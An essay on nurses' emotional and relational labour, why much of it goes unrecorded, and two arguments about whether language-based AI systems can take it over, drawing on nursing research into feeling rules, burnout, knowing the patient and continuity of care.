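# Emotional and relational labour in nursing, and why it resists textual description

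## What nurses' emotional work is, and two arguments about automating it

Emotional and relational labour in nursing is the work of managing both the nurse's and the patient's feelings, and of building the trust that much of the rest of care depends on. Nursing researchers have studied it since the late 1980s, when they borrowed the idea from the sociology of service work. Little of it appears in patients' records, and some of it may be impossible to put into words. This matters in practice now that hospitals use software that talks with patients and writes about them.

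In an invented but ordinary case, a woman on a surgical ward is due to have a hip operation at half past nine, and the nurse who comes to prepare her is running twenty minutes late. While he checks her wristband, she asks how long she will be asleep. He tells her, but two questions later she asks again. He puts the clipboard down, pulls up a chair, and says it will take about two hours and he will be on the ward when she comes back. His hand is on her wrist, partly to take her pulse. She talks for a minute about her husband, who had a bad time after an operation in the same hospital. Then the nurse finishes the checklist, phones the operating theatre to warn them of the delay, asks a colleague to start another patient's antibiotic, and types, "Checklist complete. Anxious, reassured."

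Jackson, Anderson and Maben (2021), in *What is nursing work?*, reviewed 121 articles from 1953 onwards and found four kinds of labour, all of which occur in the few minutes of the invented case. Physical labour is work that nurses do with their bodies, including posture as well as lifting. One study in the review describes nurses adopting relaxed postures to make patients comfortable, and the nurse in the invented case sits down for roughly the same reason. Cognitive labour is all of a nurse's mental work, including what researchers call stacking, which means keeping a changing list of tasks in mind. Nurses typically hold about 15 priorities at once and shift their attention every six or seven minutes, so the nurse probably still has the antibiotic in mind while he sits. Organisational labour is arranging what patients, families and the hospital need so that patients move safely through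 the system. In this case it includes the phone call and the request to a colleague. The review's classic example of emotional labour is a nurse who feels panic but projects calm so as not to alarm the patients. The nurse in the invented case hides only that he is late.

Although listed separately, the categories overlap. A nurse holding a frightened patient's wrist takes a pulse and steadies the patient with the same touch, and nobody could say how much of the time went to each task.

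Of the 121 articles, 53 deal with emotional labour, 24 with cognitive, 14 with physical and one with organisational labour, while 29 combine several. The search terms included the word "labour", which may have favoured literature that uses it. The recurring complaint in the 53 articles is that employers expect emotional labour from nurses but do not teach it, support it or recognise it as real work. Emotional labour is therefore missing more from wards' own records and plans than from the research literature.

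### Hochschild's terms

The vocabulary comes from Hochschild's *The managed heart* (2012), first published in 1983, which draws heavily on her observation of flight attendants at Delta Airlines. She defines emotional labour as work that requires a person to "induce or suppress feeling" to keep up an outward appearance that produces the proper state of mind in someone else. The worker sells this effort for a wage. She calls the same effort in private life, such as at a funeral or with in-laws, emotion work.

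Feeling rules are shared expectations about what one ought to feel or show in a situation. People mostly notice these rules when they fail to meet them. Hochschild's example is a bride who cries on the way to her wedding and tells herself to be happy because brides are supposed to be. A nurse who is running late and hears the same question twice may feel a flash of irritation while knowing that one should not be irritated with frightened people.

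He can deal with the gap in two ways. In surface acting he changes only what he shows, keeping his voice level while he stays irritated. In deep acting he works on the feeling itself, so that the right manner follows without pretence. Hochschild describes two methods of deep acting. One is urging oneself to feel differently, and the other is a trained use of the imagination, which she takes from the theatre director Stanislavski. One flight attendant used her imagination on passengers who shouted at her. She told herself that a man who drank too much was probably scared of flying, and she pictured him as a little child, after which she no longer got angry. The nurse who hears a repeated question as fear does something similar, but his emotional labour is also a clinical assessment of the patient, and it may well be correct.

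The concept of emotional labour is popular in nursing, but it is less clear how well nurses fit it. Hochschild says that jobs requiring emotional labour have three features: face-to-face or voice-to-voice contact with the public, the production of an emotional state in another person, and some control by the employer over the worker's emotional activity. She thinks doctors and social workers meet only the first two conditions, since they supervise themselves by professional norms. She wrote that some nurses do emotional labour and some do not, and she named nurses among the groups she hoped others would study. Nursing researchers did so and revised the concept a good deal.

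She remarks that a flight attendant whose friendliness visibly takes effort has done the job badly. If the same is true on a ward, emotional labour done well will not look like labour to the patient or to a manager passing the bed.

Relational work is building and keeping the trust, familiarity and mutual understanding through which a nurse gives care. A nurse can do emotional labour for a stranger in a minute, but relational work develops over repeated contact and depends on what two people have learned about each other.

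### Systems that work through language

*Large Language Models in Nursing Education*, a 2025 concept analysis, defines a large language model as an AI system that learns from large amounts of text how to produce, analyse and summarise text. A language-based system is software that uses such a model to read, write or speak with patients or staff.

Some of these systems are agents that contact patients by telephone or message after they leave hospital, monitor their symptoms and encourage them to take their medication. Others are chatbots that answer people who are worried about their health, at any hour. Kimani (2026) describes both uses in *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, along with a less conspicuous one, software that drafts sympathetic replies to the messages patients send through a hospital's online portal. She also observes that hospitals and governments routinely justify such systems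 by citing the shortage of nurses, which the World Health Organization puts at 5.8 million worldwide.

Other systems help nurses with documentation. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that several hospitals in Taiwan use to prepare the notes that one shift of nurses passes to the next. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that turns a nurse's spoken account into a note under four headings: data, action, response and teaching. In a note on the frightened woman, her anxiety would go under data and the nurse's reassurance under action, and the note would be about as informative as the line the nurse typed himself.

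Nurses tend to welcome help with charting. In *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, a 2026 interview study, participants described records and forms as tedious work they would gladly give up to spend more time at the bedside, which one called "the core of nursing". They regard the written record as the least important part of their work, though it is the part other people can read.

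### Why work goes missing from text

Allen writes in *Making visible the unseen elements of nursing* that much nursing work "cannot easily be explained". That could mean several things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. At least four separate reasons could account for what the line "Anxious, reassured" leaves out.

In the simplest case, nobody wrote the information down. The nurse could have recorded that the patient's husband had a bad time after surgery in the same hospital, and the evening shift might have been glad to know it. The fact could be put into words, but the nurse was late and the form had no box for it.

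People may also have left the work vague or thought it not worth naming. "Reassured" describes what happened, but it covers both a pat on the arm and ten minutes of patient listening, and nobody on the ward expects a more precise word. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, hold that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people always see work through selected indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object. Comforting someone leaves few such indicators. Vagueness can also suit the people doing the work. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to a collection of studies of invisible work, warns that revealing work may have drawbacks and that employees sometimes need the freedom not to account for everything.

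Another obstacle is that nurses cannot always say how they do this work. Asked how he knew that the second question was about fear, the nurse may answer that he just knew. One participant in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, a 2026 study of critical care nurses, said that on entering a room she could understand many things from a patient's "facial expression, colour, and behaviours". A novice could learn from her description where to look, but not what to conclude. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit, though it is disputed whether nurses' knowledge is tacit in any strong sense.

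Finally, words may lose what mattered. Even if the nurse were unusually articulate and wrote a full page on what he did and why, the page would not slow anybody's breathing. *Why care resists coding* (Wagner, 2026) makes a related point about touch, which can come across as reassuring, merely procedural or intrusive, depending on consent, timing and the history between the two people. A description can mention the hand on the wrist and even the history, but perhaps it cannot have the effect that the hand had.

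These reasons call for different remedies. With a few more minutes and a free-text box, nurses would be able to record what they now leave out, and a better vocabulary might make vague descriptions more precise. Neither would help much with skills that nurses cannot explain, although apprentices learn such skills by watching. If putting the work into words loses what matters about it, no improvement in record-keeping will recover it. Several reasons can apply to one event, so thin nursing notes do not show which reasons apply.

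### The capability argument

Two arguments against handing this work to language-based systems start from its absence from text. They are easy to mistake for one another. The capability argument runs as follows:

1. What makes nurses' emotional and relational work succeed is something that words cannot express.
2. A language-based system learns from words and acts through words.
3. A system that learns and acts only through words can neither acquire nor deliver what words cannot express.
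4. Therefore a language-based system cannot do this work, however fluent it becomes.

The first premise needs one of the two stronger reasons, that the skill is tacit or that words lose what mattered. The fact that busy nurses skip the notes doesn't support it. The choice of reason also changes the argument, because each points to a different difficulty and a system might overcome only one. If the skill is tacit, the system is hard to train because no text explains how to do the work. The loss in words is instead a problem at the bedside, where the system has only words to offer.

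The second premise holds less strictly for speech than for typed messages, because a telephone agent's voice also has pace and tone. An objection to the third premise is that text can display a skill without describing it. Someone who read ten thousand good letters of condolence might learn to write one, even though none of them explains how to console.

Many people accept the conclusion for other reasons, which could still hold even if a manual could describe a nurse's skill completely. The sociologist Allison Pugh observed and talked with more than 100 people whose jobs depend on close personal contact, including therapists and chaplains, and she holds that relationships cannot be automated (Eisenberg, *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*). Another nurse in the critical care study said that robots cannot be expected to understand "something they have not experienced". For Wagner,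 the decisive point is that a patient needs someone who can be held responsible for how they read her vulnerability and who will revise their response over time. Kimani grants that the software often comforts people, but objects that it takes no responsibility for them.

### The records argument

The records argument concerns the people who plan automation and the information they have in front of them:

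1. Managers and designers decide what to automate from descriptions of the job, such as records, task lists and time measurements.
2. Those descriptions omit much of nurses' emotional and relational work.
3. A plan that reassigns the described tasks sets aside no time or staff for work that the descriptions omit.
4. Work without time or staff mostly stops.
5. Therefore automation planned from records will remove work that nobody has counted, and nobody will have decided to remove it.

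Nardi comes close to saying this. She writes that when organisations restructure, invisible but valuable work often disappears because no one recognises that it is being done, so the new plan allots it no time or people. She was writing in 1998 about digital libraries and early software agents, and the argument does not depend on language models, since a paper form could do the same damage.

Her best example comes from telephone operators. Their employer regarded directory enquiries as rote work, and designers modelled a partly automated service on a standard call. Michael Muller, who studied operators at the American company US West, found that they were constantly helping callers work out what to ask for. The standard call left this help out, and the first design was poor. Once Muller and his colleagues had identified the omission, they reworked the exchange between machine and operator.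 Customers and operators then accepted the service more readily, and each enquiry took less of the operators' time.

On the surgical ward, the equivalent would be a tablet that takes patients through the pre-operative checklist the evening before. Nominally, it would replace the checklist and save the nurse eight minutes. Those eight minutes also included the chair, the second answer and the conversation about the husband, which the plan didn't list separately.

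Any of the four reasons for missing text supports the second premise of this argument, even the mundane one that nobody wrote it down. The premises make no claim about what software can do, so the records argument can hold even if the capability argument fails. According to La Vie des idées' *The Irreducible Link*, Pugh points out that the boundary between human and automatable work has already shifted several times. If it shifts again, and a language-based system learns to calm a frightened patient as well as any nurse, a hospital that buys software from a list of recorded tasks will still order a system to complete the checklist and test whether it does. The hospital will not list comforting patients as a requirement, even though software that can do it is available.

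## Managing feelings as part of a nurse's job

### How nursing took over the concept

Hochschild studied flight attendants, who looked after passengers for a few hours. In the 1980s the British sociologist Nicky James applied the idea of emotional labour to a unit for dying patients, where she worked alongside the nurses as a participant observer. In 1989 she defined it as the labour of dealing with other people's feelings, and she treated the regulation of emotion as its core. While Hochschild starts from the worker's own feeling, James starts from the other person's grief or fear, so whatever the nurse does about it counts, presumably including help that takes no inner effort.

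James's 1992 formula, "care = organisation + physical labour + emotional labour", is closer to an inventory than a usable equation. Its main use is to show that the parts compete for the same hours. Although hospices valued emotional care more than most institutions did, James found that physical tasks determined the daily schedule and that nurses fitted conversation with dying patients around those tasks.

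Pam Smith interviewed student nurses in England in the 1980s to find out how nurses learn this work. She published a book on it in 1992 and revisited it in 2012. Most of the students were apprentices on a health service wage, and together they gave about three quarters of frontline care, as Smith recalls in *What's in a smile?* (2025). They told her that it was hard work to keep smiling and stay calm. How well they managed depended a good deal on the ward sister, the senior nurse in charge. Sisters influenced the staff nurses, who in turn influenced the students. One student felt more at ease under a caring sister because she no longer had to "take the caring attitude of the whole ward on my shoulders".

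Students today are supernumerary, meaning that the ward doesn't count them as staff. New graduates told Smith that the ward manager still matters, though not all of them had learned much from theirs. *A qualitative thematic review* (Riley and Weiss, 2016), which covers 13 studies of emotional labour in healthcare, describes a 1998 study by Helen Staden in which nurses instead saw emotional labour as a life skill they had acquired through living. Neither account gives formal teaching much of a role. This could be because nobody can explain the skill, or because nobody thought to put it on the syllabus.

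### Authentic care as a gift

Hochschild's terms describe acting, but many nurses would say that much of the time they aren't acting. Bolton (2000) made this objection in *Who cares?*, a study of gynaecology nurses in an English hospital. Their patients included women losing babies through late miscarriage or late termination, and the nurses called their work "emotionful". Bolton accepts that nurses manage their emotions to appear professionally detached, but she argues that the term "emotional labour" leaves out the many occasions when they also offer patients authentic care.

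Bolton uses another of Hochschild's ideas, the gift, to describe occasions when nurses do more than their job requires. In private life, people make an emotional effort for one another without expecting a return. On Bolton's view, a nurse who stays with a grieving woman for longer than she has to is giving her a similar gift, which the hospital did not pay for. Bolton also noticed how much the nurses joked. Humour helped them manage grief, frustration and anger on the ward, which is hard to explain with a theory about smiling for customers.

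Paul Brook replied in 2009 that no worker in an organisation is truly free of its demands on their feelings. Riley and Weiss cite the economist Nancy Folbre's point that employers may profit from the satisfaction their staff take in caring. For example, a nurse may stay an extra half hour for the patient's sake, and the hospital does not pay for that time.

Bolton and Brook are partly answering different questions. Bolton asks where the feeling comes from, while Brook asks who controls the setting and who gains, and a sincere feeling can still save an employer money. The bigger difficulty for Bolton is that interviews can't establish that a nurse's feeling is independent of what the ward expects. Successful deep acting produces a real feeling, so a nurse who talked herself into sympathy at the start of a shift might give the same interview as one who simply felt it. Interviews can establish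 that nurses regard their care as authentic, which probably matters for why they stay in the job. Bolton herself warns that her gynaecology nurses may be a special case.

Jason Rodriquez's study of an American nursing home, also in the review, describes a home that valued medical care above building relationships with residents. Staff still formed attachments, partly to keep their self-respect. When one resident was dying in hospital, a nurse sent him his favourite pillow. Some of this work therefore continued, although the records argument assumes that work without time or staff mostly stops. It relied on the workers' goodwill, however, and planners who don't know about the work can't tell how much goodwill it is using up.

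### Theodosius's three purposes

An observer can see only the feelings a nurse shows. Catherine Theodosius therefore asked nurses to keep diaries, which revealed a good deal of guilt, anger and frustration. Riley and Weiss describe a nurse who suppressed disgust or anger towards a patient and conveyed sympathy instead. Theodosius thinks that nurses do some of this unconsciously, and that research on emotional labour tends to overlook it. But the nurses could write about such episodes in their diaries, so at least part of the work had gone undescribed because nobody had asked them about it.

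In her 2008 book on emotional labour in health care, Theodosius sorts the work by its purpose. Therapeutic emotional labour builds a relationship that helps the patient recover emotionally or cope. Instrumental emotional labour gets a clinical task done with less fear or pain, as when a nurse's confident manner keeps a patient still for an injection. Collegial emotional labour takes place between staff and helps them share information and cooperate. The nurse on the surgical ward does the therapeutic kind when he listens to the story about the husband, and his level voice during the wristband check is probably instrumental. If the person who answers the phone in the operating theatre is cross about the delay, the nurse will need the collegial kind as well.

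Most discussion of nurses' feelings leaves colleagues out. A study in Riley and Weiss's review reported that doctors on Canadian hospital wards often took nurses' emotional labour for granted, which led to disengagement and conflict between the professions. Nurses also do emotional labour away from the bedside. Those on NHS Direct, an English telephone advice line, had to manage the feelings of callers they could not see. They found this difficult and felt that their managers were detached from the emotional demands of the job.

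### Feeling rules in an emergency department

The feelings expected of nurses vary by specialty. Nurses in operating theatres keep the mood light, neonatal nurses try to appear calm around critically ill babies, and palliative nurses hide their guilt and anger when they can't give a patient a good death. Kirk, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t have any emotions*, draw these examples from earlier research and then set out the feeling rules of emergency nursing.

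Kate Kirk observed two English emergency departments for 200 hours and interviewed 18 nursing staff. She was a nurse, had worked in one of the departments, and knew four of the people she interviewed. That probably made them franker with her, but it could also have led her to see what she already believed. To guard against this, she invited the nurses to challenge her interpretations and had her co-authors test her coding of the data.

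One rule is to feel tough, fearless and detached. A nurse called Lucy (the names are pseudonyms) told Kirk that "there's not much time for faffing around here". Lara, who had left the department, described colleagues who chose to work there because they did not want to wash and dress people, but "want to assess them, want to move them on".

Emergency nurses must also feel calm and in control, and hide that they are busy. Carly described smiling, telling patients the plan and then "whisking off to take the next patient", while behind the doors the resuscitation area was two beds short. Sometimes a nurse notices that a patient is in danger before the patient does, and hides that too.

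The rule nurses seem to resent most is that they should feel empathy, not resentment, even for people who didn't need to come. Evie, a nurse, said she could feel "a bit resentful" towards patients who came in repeatedly with problems that seemed self-inflicted. Empathy came more easily when the nurse thought the patient had a legitimate claim on the department, so a patient whose illness made them aggressive took less emotional labour than a polite one with a trivial complaint. A nurse may go straight from a traumatic case to a patient with a broken finger, who doesn't know why the nurse might show little sympathy.

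The last rule is not to feel too much distress or grief. Sally had lost a relative around the time one of her patients died, and she didn't want to keep working in resuscitation. Her manager sent her back. "And then it goes away," she said of the apprehension. Nurses who needed a moment to themselves went to a corridor or the sluice, the small room where staff dispose of waste.

These rules conflict, since the same nurse is supposed to be detached and to feel empathy. Kirk and colleagues connect the conflict to gender, because the emergency department's toughness is seen as masculine and the warmth that many nurses associate with their profession is seen as feminine. Some nurses never resolved the conflict and told Kirk, "I'm not an ED nurse." Several of them had left nursing or were thinking about leaving.

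Time pressure makes the conflict worse. English emergency departments have a target to assess, treat and then admit or discharge every patient within four hours of arrival. To keep patients moving, nurses ration care, leaving out some of what a patient needs because they lack the time or staff. Kirk and colleagues argue that nurses ration feeling as well as tasks. They watched nurses hold back in conversations with patients, using emotional labour as a defence against getting to know them.

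This partly fits the records argument. The target measures when a patient leaves, not how much nurses listen, and listening was among the things they cut back. But other emotional labour continued. Nurses who had no time to ease a patient's fear still had to hide their lack of time, which they found tiring. A manager who counted emotional labour in such a department would find plenty, and might wrongly conclude that patients were getting plenty of comfort.

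The study also complicates Bolton's account. Hochschild's third condition for emotional labour was that the employer has some control over it, and Sally's manager clearly did. Yet much of the pressure came from colleagues and from the nurses' own idea of what a good emergency nurse is like. The study covered two departments, so it can't show how far either finding extends to quieter wards.

### What the work costs nurses

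Research on the harms of managing feelings at work mostly concerns burnout, a state of lasting work stress. A common questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, divides burnout into emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (an impersonal attitude towards people in one's care) and a reduced sense of accomplishment.

*Emotional Labor and Burnout Among Nurses* (Kaya, 2026), the newest meta-analysis confined to nurses, pools seven studies and finds a moderate positive relationship between emotional labour and burnout. That result is for emotional labour as a whole, and the more interesting question is whether surface acting and deep acting relate to burnout differently.

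Yin, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional labour strategies and job burnout*, pooled 84 studies of 28,242 Chinese employees in various occupations. People who often faked feelings (surface acting) tended to be more burnt out, with a correlation of 0.25, while those who worked on the feelings themselves (deep acting) tended to be less so, with a correlation of −0.27. Neither relationship is strong, as each kind of acting shares only about 6 or 7 per cent of its variation with burnout (the correlation squared). The correlations also differed between occupations, so these figures may not hold for nurses.

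Studies of nurses alone mostly find the same pattern. *The Experience of Emotional Labor and Its Related Factors among Nurses* (Ha, Park and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 131 studies of Korean hospital nurses, 12 of which separated surface acting from deep acting. Surface acting was associated with more burnout, while deep acting had either no significant association with burnout or a negative one. The apparent benefit of deep acting is less certain than the harm associated with surface acting. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011), a meta-analysis of 95 studies across occupations, found that poor well-being correlated at 0.39 to 0.48 with surface acting and with the clash between felt and required emotion, but found only weak relationships for deep acting.

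Some surveys of nurses report much larger figures. *The relationship among emotion regulation, emotional labor, and job burnout* (2026) reports a correlation with burnout of 0.71 for surface acting and −0.48 for deep acting. The first figure would mean that surface acting and burnout share half their variation. When the same nurse answers both sets of questions, a correlation that high suggests that the questions partly measure the same thing, perhaps how bad work feels at the moment.

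Other studies have found the opposite. A 2025 survey of obstetric nurses, *Analysis of the mediating effect of occupational burnout*, found that every kind of emotional labour, including deep acting and expressing genuine feeling, was associated with more burnout. In *The relationship between emotional labour and job satisfaction in nursing*, nurses who did more deep acting were less satisfied with their jobs.

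Part of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of deep acting. For Hochschild, it is an effort to change what one feels. *Self-worth, emotional labor, work engagement, and anxiety among nurses*, a 2026 study, describes it as "a natural expression of the individual's internal state", which is closer to Bolton's authentic care and nearly the opposite of acting. If researchers use the same term for both the effort to feel sympathy and sympathy that needs no effort, their conflicting results are unsurprising.

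*Collegial surface acting emotional labour, burnout and intention to leave* (Theodosius, Koulouglioti and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 118 nurses in one English hospital trust. Emotional labour with colleagues was as strongly correlated with emotional exhaustion as emotional labour with patients (0.36 for each). Faking feelings with either group was associated with thoughts of leaving the current job, but only faking them with patients was associated with thoughts of leaving the organisation or the profession.

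Nearly all of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers surveyed each nurse only once. Ha, Park and colleagues restricted their review to cross-sectional studies, and this excluded only two. A single survey can't show whether surface acting or burnout came first. Surface acting may wear nurses out, but nurses who are already worn out may also fake sympathy because they lack the energy to feel it. A short-staffed ward could cause both, and Kirk's observations make that quite likely. Statistical adjustment can account only for the factors that researchers measured. *The moderating effect of cognitive re-evaluation*, a survey of 241 psychiatric nurses in China, finds that surface acting is still associated with burnout after adjustment for demographic and work-related factors, but the direction of any effect remains unknown.

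Surveys also miss the nurses who have already left. In the English trust, nurses near retirement reported less deep acting with colleagues and a greater sense of accomplishment than new nurses did. Experience may have changed them, or the nurses who found the work hardest may have left years earlier. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same nurses over time, or train a randomly chosen group in deep acting and compare them with the rest.

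Another gap, the lack of evidence from patients, matters more here than the direction of cause. Theodosius and colleagues included no patients in their study, and the correlations with burnout concern only the nurse. These correlations give some idea of the strain on a nurse of seeming sympathetic, but they don't show whether anyone felt comforted.

### A nurse who feels nothing

Suppose the nurse on the surgical ward feels nothing about the woman waiting for her operation, so he has no irritation to hide or sympathy to show. He still recognises the fear in her repeated question and does everything he did before, and she calms down just the same. Has he done emotional labour?

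The nurse is an odd case on Hochschild's account. He displays warmth he doesn't feel, which looks like surface acting, but her definition refers to inducing or suppressing feeling, and he does neither. If the manner has become a habit, it may not even take effort. He also breaks a feeling rule, since nurses are supposed to feel for frightened people, although nobody on the ward could tell. James's definition covers him because he dealt with another person's feelings and did it well. Theodosius's categories are based on purpose, so they would count the conversation as therapeutic. Bolton would presumably not call it authentic care, though the nurse might still have given the woman ten minutes that his job didn't require.

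The questionnaires poorly capture the work of a nurse who shows warmth but feels indifferent. One item in the scale that Theodosius and colleagues used asks how often a nurse resists expressing true feelings. He could honestly answer "never", which would lower his score for surface acting, and the burnout questionnaire might record his indifference as depersonalisation. Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and Wax (2012), in *Moving emotional labor beyond surface and deep acting*, propose sorting emotional labour by whether felt and displayed emotions match, and they associate harm with a mismatch. His emotions do not match, but showing warmth while feeling nothing is surely easier than showing it while feeling disgust, and a theory of mismatch ought to distinguish the two.

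It also matters how he came to feel nothing. Some nurses are steady by temperament and have never been much moved by strangers. Others, like Sally, learn on the job to let the feeling fade. Both kinds might comfort the woman equally well this morning, but only the second has lost something, and a hospital should worry about that nurse even if no patient complains. Nurses themselves don't regard all detachment as a failing. *What do we know about emotional labour in nursing?*, a review of 27 papers, describes emotional labour as a professional competence that lets nurses balance engagement with a suitable degree of detachment.

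The case suggests that the concept combines managing one's own feelings with managing someone else's, and that a nurse can do one without the other. If the unfeeling nurse succeeds, his success must depend on what he noticed, when he sat down and how he spoke, rather than on a feeling. Anyone who argues that the essential part of comforting can't be put into words would have to find that part in those actions, at least in cases like this one.

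A nurse's feelings can matter to the patient. A nurse who is moved may notice fear sooner, or stay longer when staying is inconvenient. Some comfort also works only because the other person believes the feeling is real. Tom, one of the emergency nurses Kirk interviewed, recalled a handful of times when he had let a bereaved family see how a death affected him. He kept his feelings in check because a parent needed him to stay in control, but he thought seeing them had helped the parent accept that it was all right to feel so bad, since "Even the nurse is crying". A nurse who felt nothing would have to fake the tears, and a parent who found out would probably no longer be comforted by them.

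## Building trust and knowing the patient

How a parent interprets a nurse's tears depends partly on their history with her. A family that has seen the same nurse every night for a week has more reason to believe her than a family she met ten minutes ago. Relational work builds this history. Emotional labour ends when the nurse stops making the effort, but the trust and familiarity between her and the family remain after her shift ends.

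Emotional and relational labour can each occur without the other. A nurse on a telephone advice line who steadies a panicking caller does emotional labour, but the two will probably never speak again. Relational labour without emotional labour might occur in a dialysis unit that a man has visited three times a week for six years. The nurse who connects him to the machine knows which chair he likes, that he dislikes talking before ten, and that he goes quiet when his blood pressure drops. On a morning when neither is upset, they exchange perhaps a dozen words, and an observer would record no emotional labour because there are no feelings to manage.

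Such a relationship can start with just listening. *Exploring Psychiatric Home-Visit Nursing Practices for Patients with Schizophrenia and Hikikomori* is about nurses who visit people in severe social withdrawal ("hikikomori" in Japanese). One nurse had trouble following the way a patient expressed himself, so the nurse just listened to what he liked and what worried him. As they got to know each other, the nurse came to see how much such patients wanted to contribute to society.

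### Peplau's phases

The American nurse Hildegard Peplau made the nurse-patient relationship the centre of nursing in a 1952 book. *Death and Dying in the Emergency Department* describes her model as a move away from the idea that nurses exist to assist doctors. Peplau divided the relationship into four overlapping phases: orientation, identification, exploitation and resolution.

Suppose the woman on the surgical ward stays for a week after her hip operation. In orientation, she accepts that she needs help and looks to a nurse for it, though she may not yet know what to ask. In identification, she begins to work with particular people, perhaps saving her questions for the nurse who pulled up the chair. Exploitation here means that she makes full use of the help on offer, asking about painkillers, stairs and who will do her shopping. In resolution, she recovers her independence and goes home.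 The relationship has succeeded if she no longer needs the nurse, whereas an airline hopes its passengers will come back.

*Applying Peplau's Interpersonal Relations Theory to Enhance Older Adults’ Health Literacy* describes three phases instead of four, but they progress in the same direction. The patient tries to reduce anxiety that comes from unmet needs, and the nurse acts at different times as educator, counsellor, leader and source of information.

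*Young Adults' Needs in Social Robot Assisted Medication Counselling*, a 2026 study, applies these phases to a robot that advises people about their medicines. It can do so because the phases describe what a patient needs at each stage without specifying who or what must provide it. Peplau's definition of nursing is stricter, since it requires a therapeutic relationship between two individuals in which the nurse engages with the patient intentionally.

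### Sentimental work

The sociologist Anselm Strauss and his colleagues came to the subject by studying hospital machinery. In a 1982 article they used the term "sentimental work" for what staff have to do because the patients they work on are alive and react to them. They thought that chronic illness and new technology had increased this work. Relative strangers now carried out many procedures, any of which could make a patient lose his composure. After a few days in hospital a patient had a thick file, yet the people treating him might know little about his life.

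Strauss and colleagues distinguished seven kinds of sentimental work. Interactional work is ordinary courtesy, such as warning a patient before pulling back the sheet. A nurse does trust work when she returns at ten as she said she would. Composure work helps someone keep self-control through a painful or frightening procedure. Biographical work means learning enough about a patient's life to treat them sensibly, and identity work means helping them work out who they will be after the illness, as with a keen runner who has lost a leg. Awareness context work means handling what a patient knows or suspects about the prognosis. Rectification work repairs the damage when somebody else has been brusque.

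This list doesn't follow the distinction between emotional labour and relational work. A stranger can do composure work in two minutes, while trust work takes effect later, once the patient has seen a few promises kept. The list also leaves out what the worker feels. The unfeeling nurse could do all seven kinds of work, although he might find identity work difficult without some idea of what the loss was like.

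### Knowing the patient

Nurses often say that they know a patient, or that they don't know one yet. In 1993 Christine Tanner, Patricia Benner and colleagues found that critical care nurses use the phrase to mean both knowing how a patient typically responds to treatment and knowing the patient as a person. For example, a nurse may know that a man's blood pressure always dips when she turns him and recovers within a minute, so she waits, whereas a nurse new to him might call a doctor.

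*Like a Dance*, a study of dementia care in institutions, shows staff using both sorts of knowledge to help someone get up in the morning. They judged whether to help a patient now or wait partly by whether he was curled under the covers or sitting on the edge of the bed. They drew on his life story and habits as well as his movements. "We have seven patients, and we consider them completely different," one said. Curling up under the covers might be a bad sign in one patient and normal in another.

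Nurses could record much of what they know about a patient in a note. "Pressure dips on turning, recovers in a minute" takes one line, and so does "not a morning person". Some of this knowledge is therefore missing from records only because nobody wrote it down, whether or not expert nurses' intuitions can be put into words.

### How often a nurse and patient meet

Peplau's phases and the knowledge that Tanner and Benner described both require the same nurse and patient to meet repeatedly. In *Relational continuity in nurse–patient contact on hospital wards*, Van Erp, Bussemaker and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in one Dutch teaching hospital. They identified which nurse had written each shift's report for 126 patients on seven wards. An average patient stayed six and a half days, about 19 shifts, and had reports from 11.4 different nurses. Of all reports, 54.3 per cent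 came from a nurse writing about that patient for the first time, and 82.7 per cent were a nurse's first or second about that patient.

On average, then, each nurse wrote fewer than two reports on a given patient. If nurses had stayed with a patient for five shifts each, four of them could have covered the whole stay. Authorship is an imperfect measure of contact, since a nurse can spend an hour with a patient whose report a colleague writes. The study also left out stays of less than three days, when a nurse and patient are even less likely to meet twice.

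The rota is part of the explanation, since most nurses in the hospital worked between 24 and 36 hours a week and each day has three shifts. But when van Erp and colleagues showed the figures to 11 nurses in focus groups, they also learned that nurses typically stayed with a patient for two or three shifts and then often withdrew because continued contact had become emotionally demanding. The nurses gave practical justifications for the change, and the researchers interpret these justifications as a way of easing the nurses' distress at falling short of their own values. The emergency nurses Kirk observed similarly held back from patients, though their contact lasted hours rather than days.

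This finding affects what a hospital should expect from more staff or a better rota. Extra time makes relational work possible, but some nurses will use part of it to move on to another patient, and they may also need help with the emotional demands. The finding also shows that records can reveal more about relationships than anyone meant to put in them. Van Erp and colleagues could tell how well nurses knew those 126 patients because the software had logged who wrote each report, so the nurses didn't have to describe the relationship themselves.

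### Organising work and the relationships it needs

Allen thinks nursing's attention to the bedside relationship has hidden much of what nurses do. *On the Challenges and Opportunities of Seeing Things Differently* (Allen, 2018) describes her 2011 study of 40 nurses in a Welsh hospital, which lasted six months and produced a field diary of half a million words. She calls what she found "organising work". Nurses gather and pass on information about patients, make sure people and materials come together at the right time, match patients with beds, and hand patients over to other teams.

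*The Invisible Work of Nurses* (2014), Allen's book on the study, opens with a ward coordinator called Maureen at half past eleven in the morning. She carries a list of every patient on the unit, with new developments in red. She has just admitted a woman and sticks a note on the medication chart asking the doctor to prescribe the woman's usual night-time sedative. Maureen is about to telephone a social worker when a specialist nurse arrives. She puts the phone down, updates the specialist on one patient, and gets her to change another patient's stoma appliance, which is interfering with wound care. Now late for a meeting about beds, she tells a lost junior doctor where to find the purple blood bottles without stopping.

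Most of this scene depends on relationships, even though nobody in it is crying. Maureen knows about the sedative because a newly arrived patient told her how she sleeps. The stoma appliance gets changed because the specialist is willing to do an unplanned favour. In *Translational Mobilisation Theory*, Allen describes how nurses also use what they know about colleagues to decide which version of a patient's story each colleague needs. In field notes included in *seeing things differently* (Allen, 2018), a nurse tells a doctor about a new patient's low blood pressure and rash, then adds that he is allergic to gluten, "but you probably don't need to know that".

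Allen repeats another researcher's estimate that organising work makes up more than 70 per cent of what nurses do. The figure is uncertain, partly because organising work is hard to separate from other care. For example, asking a new patient how she sleeps is kind, but it also gathers information for a chart.

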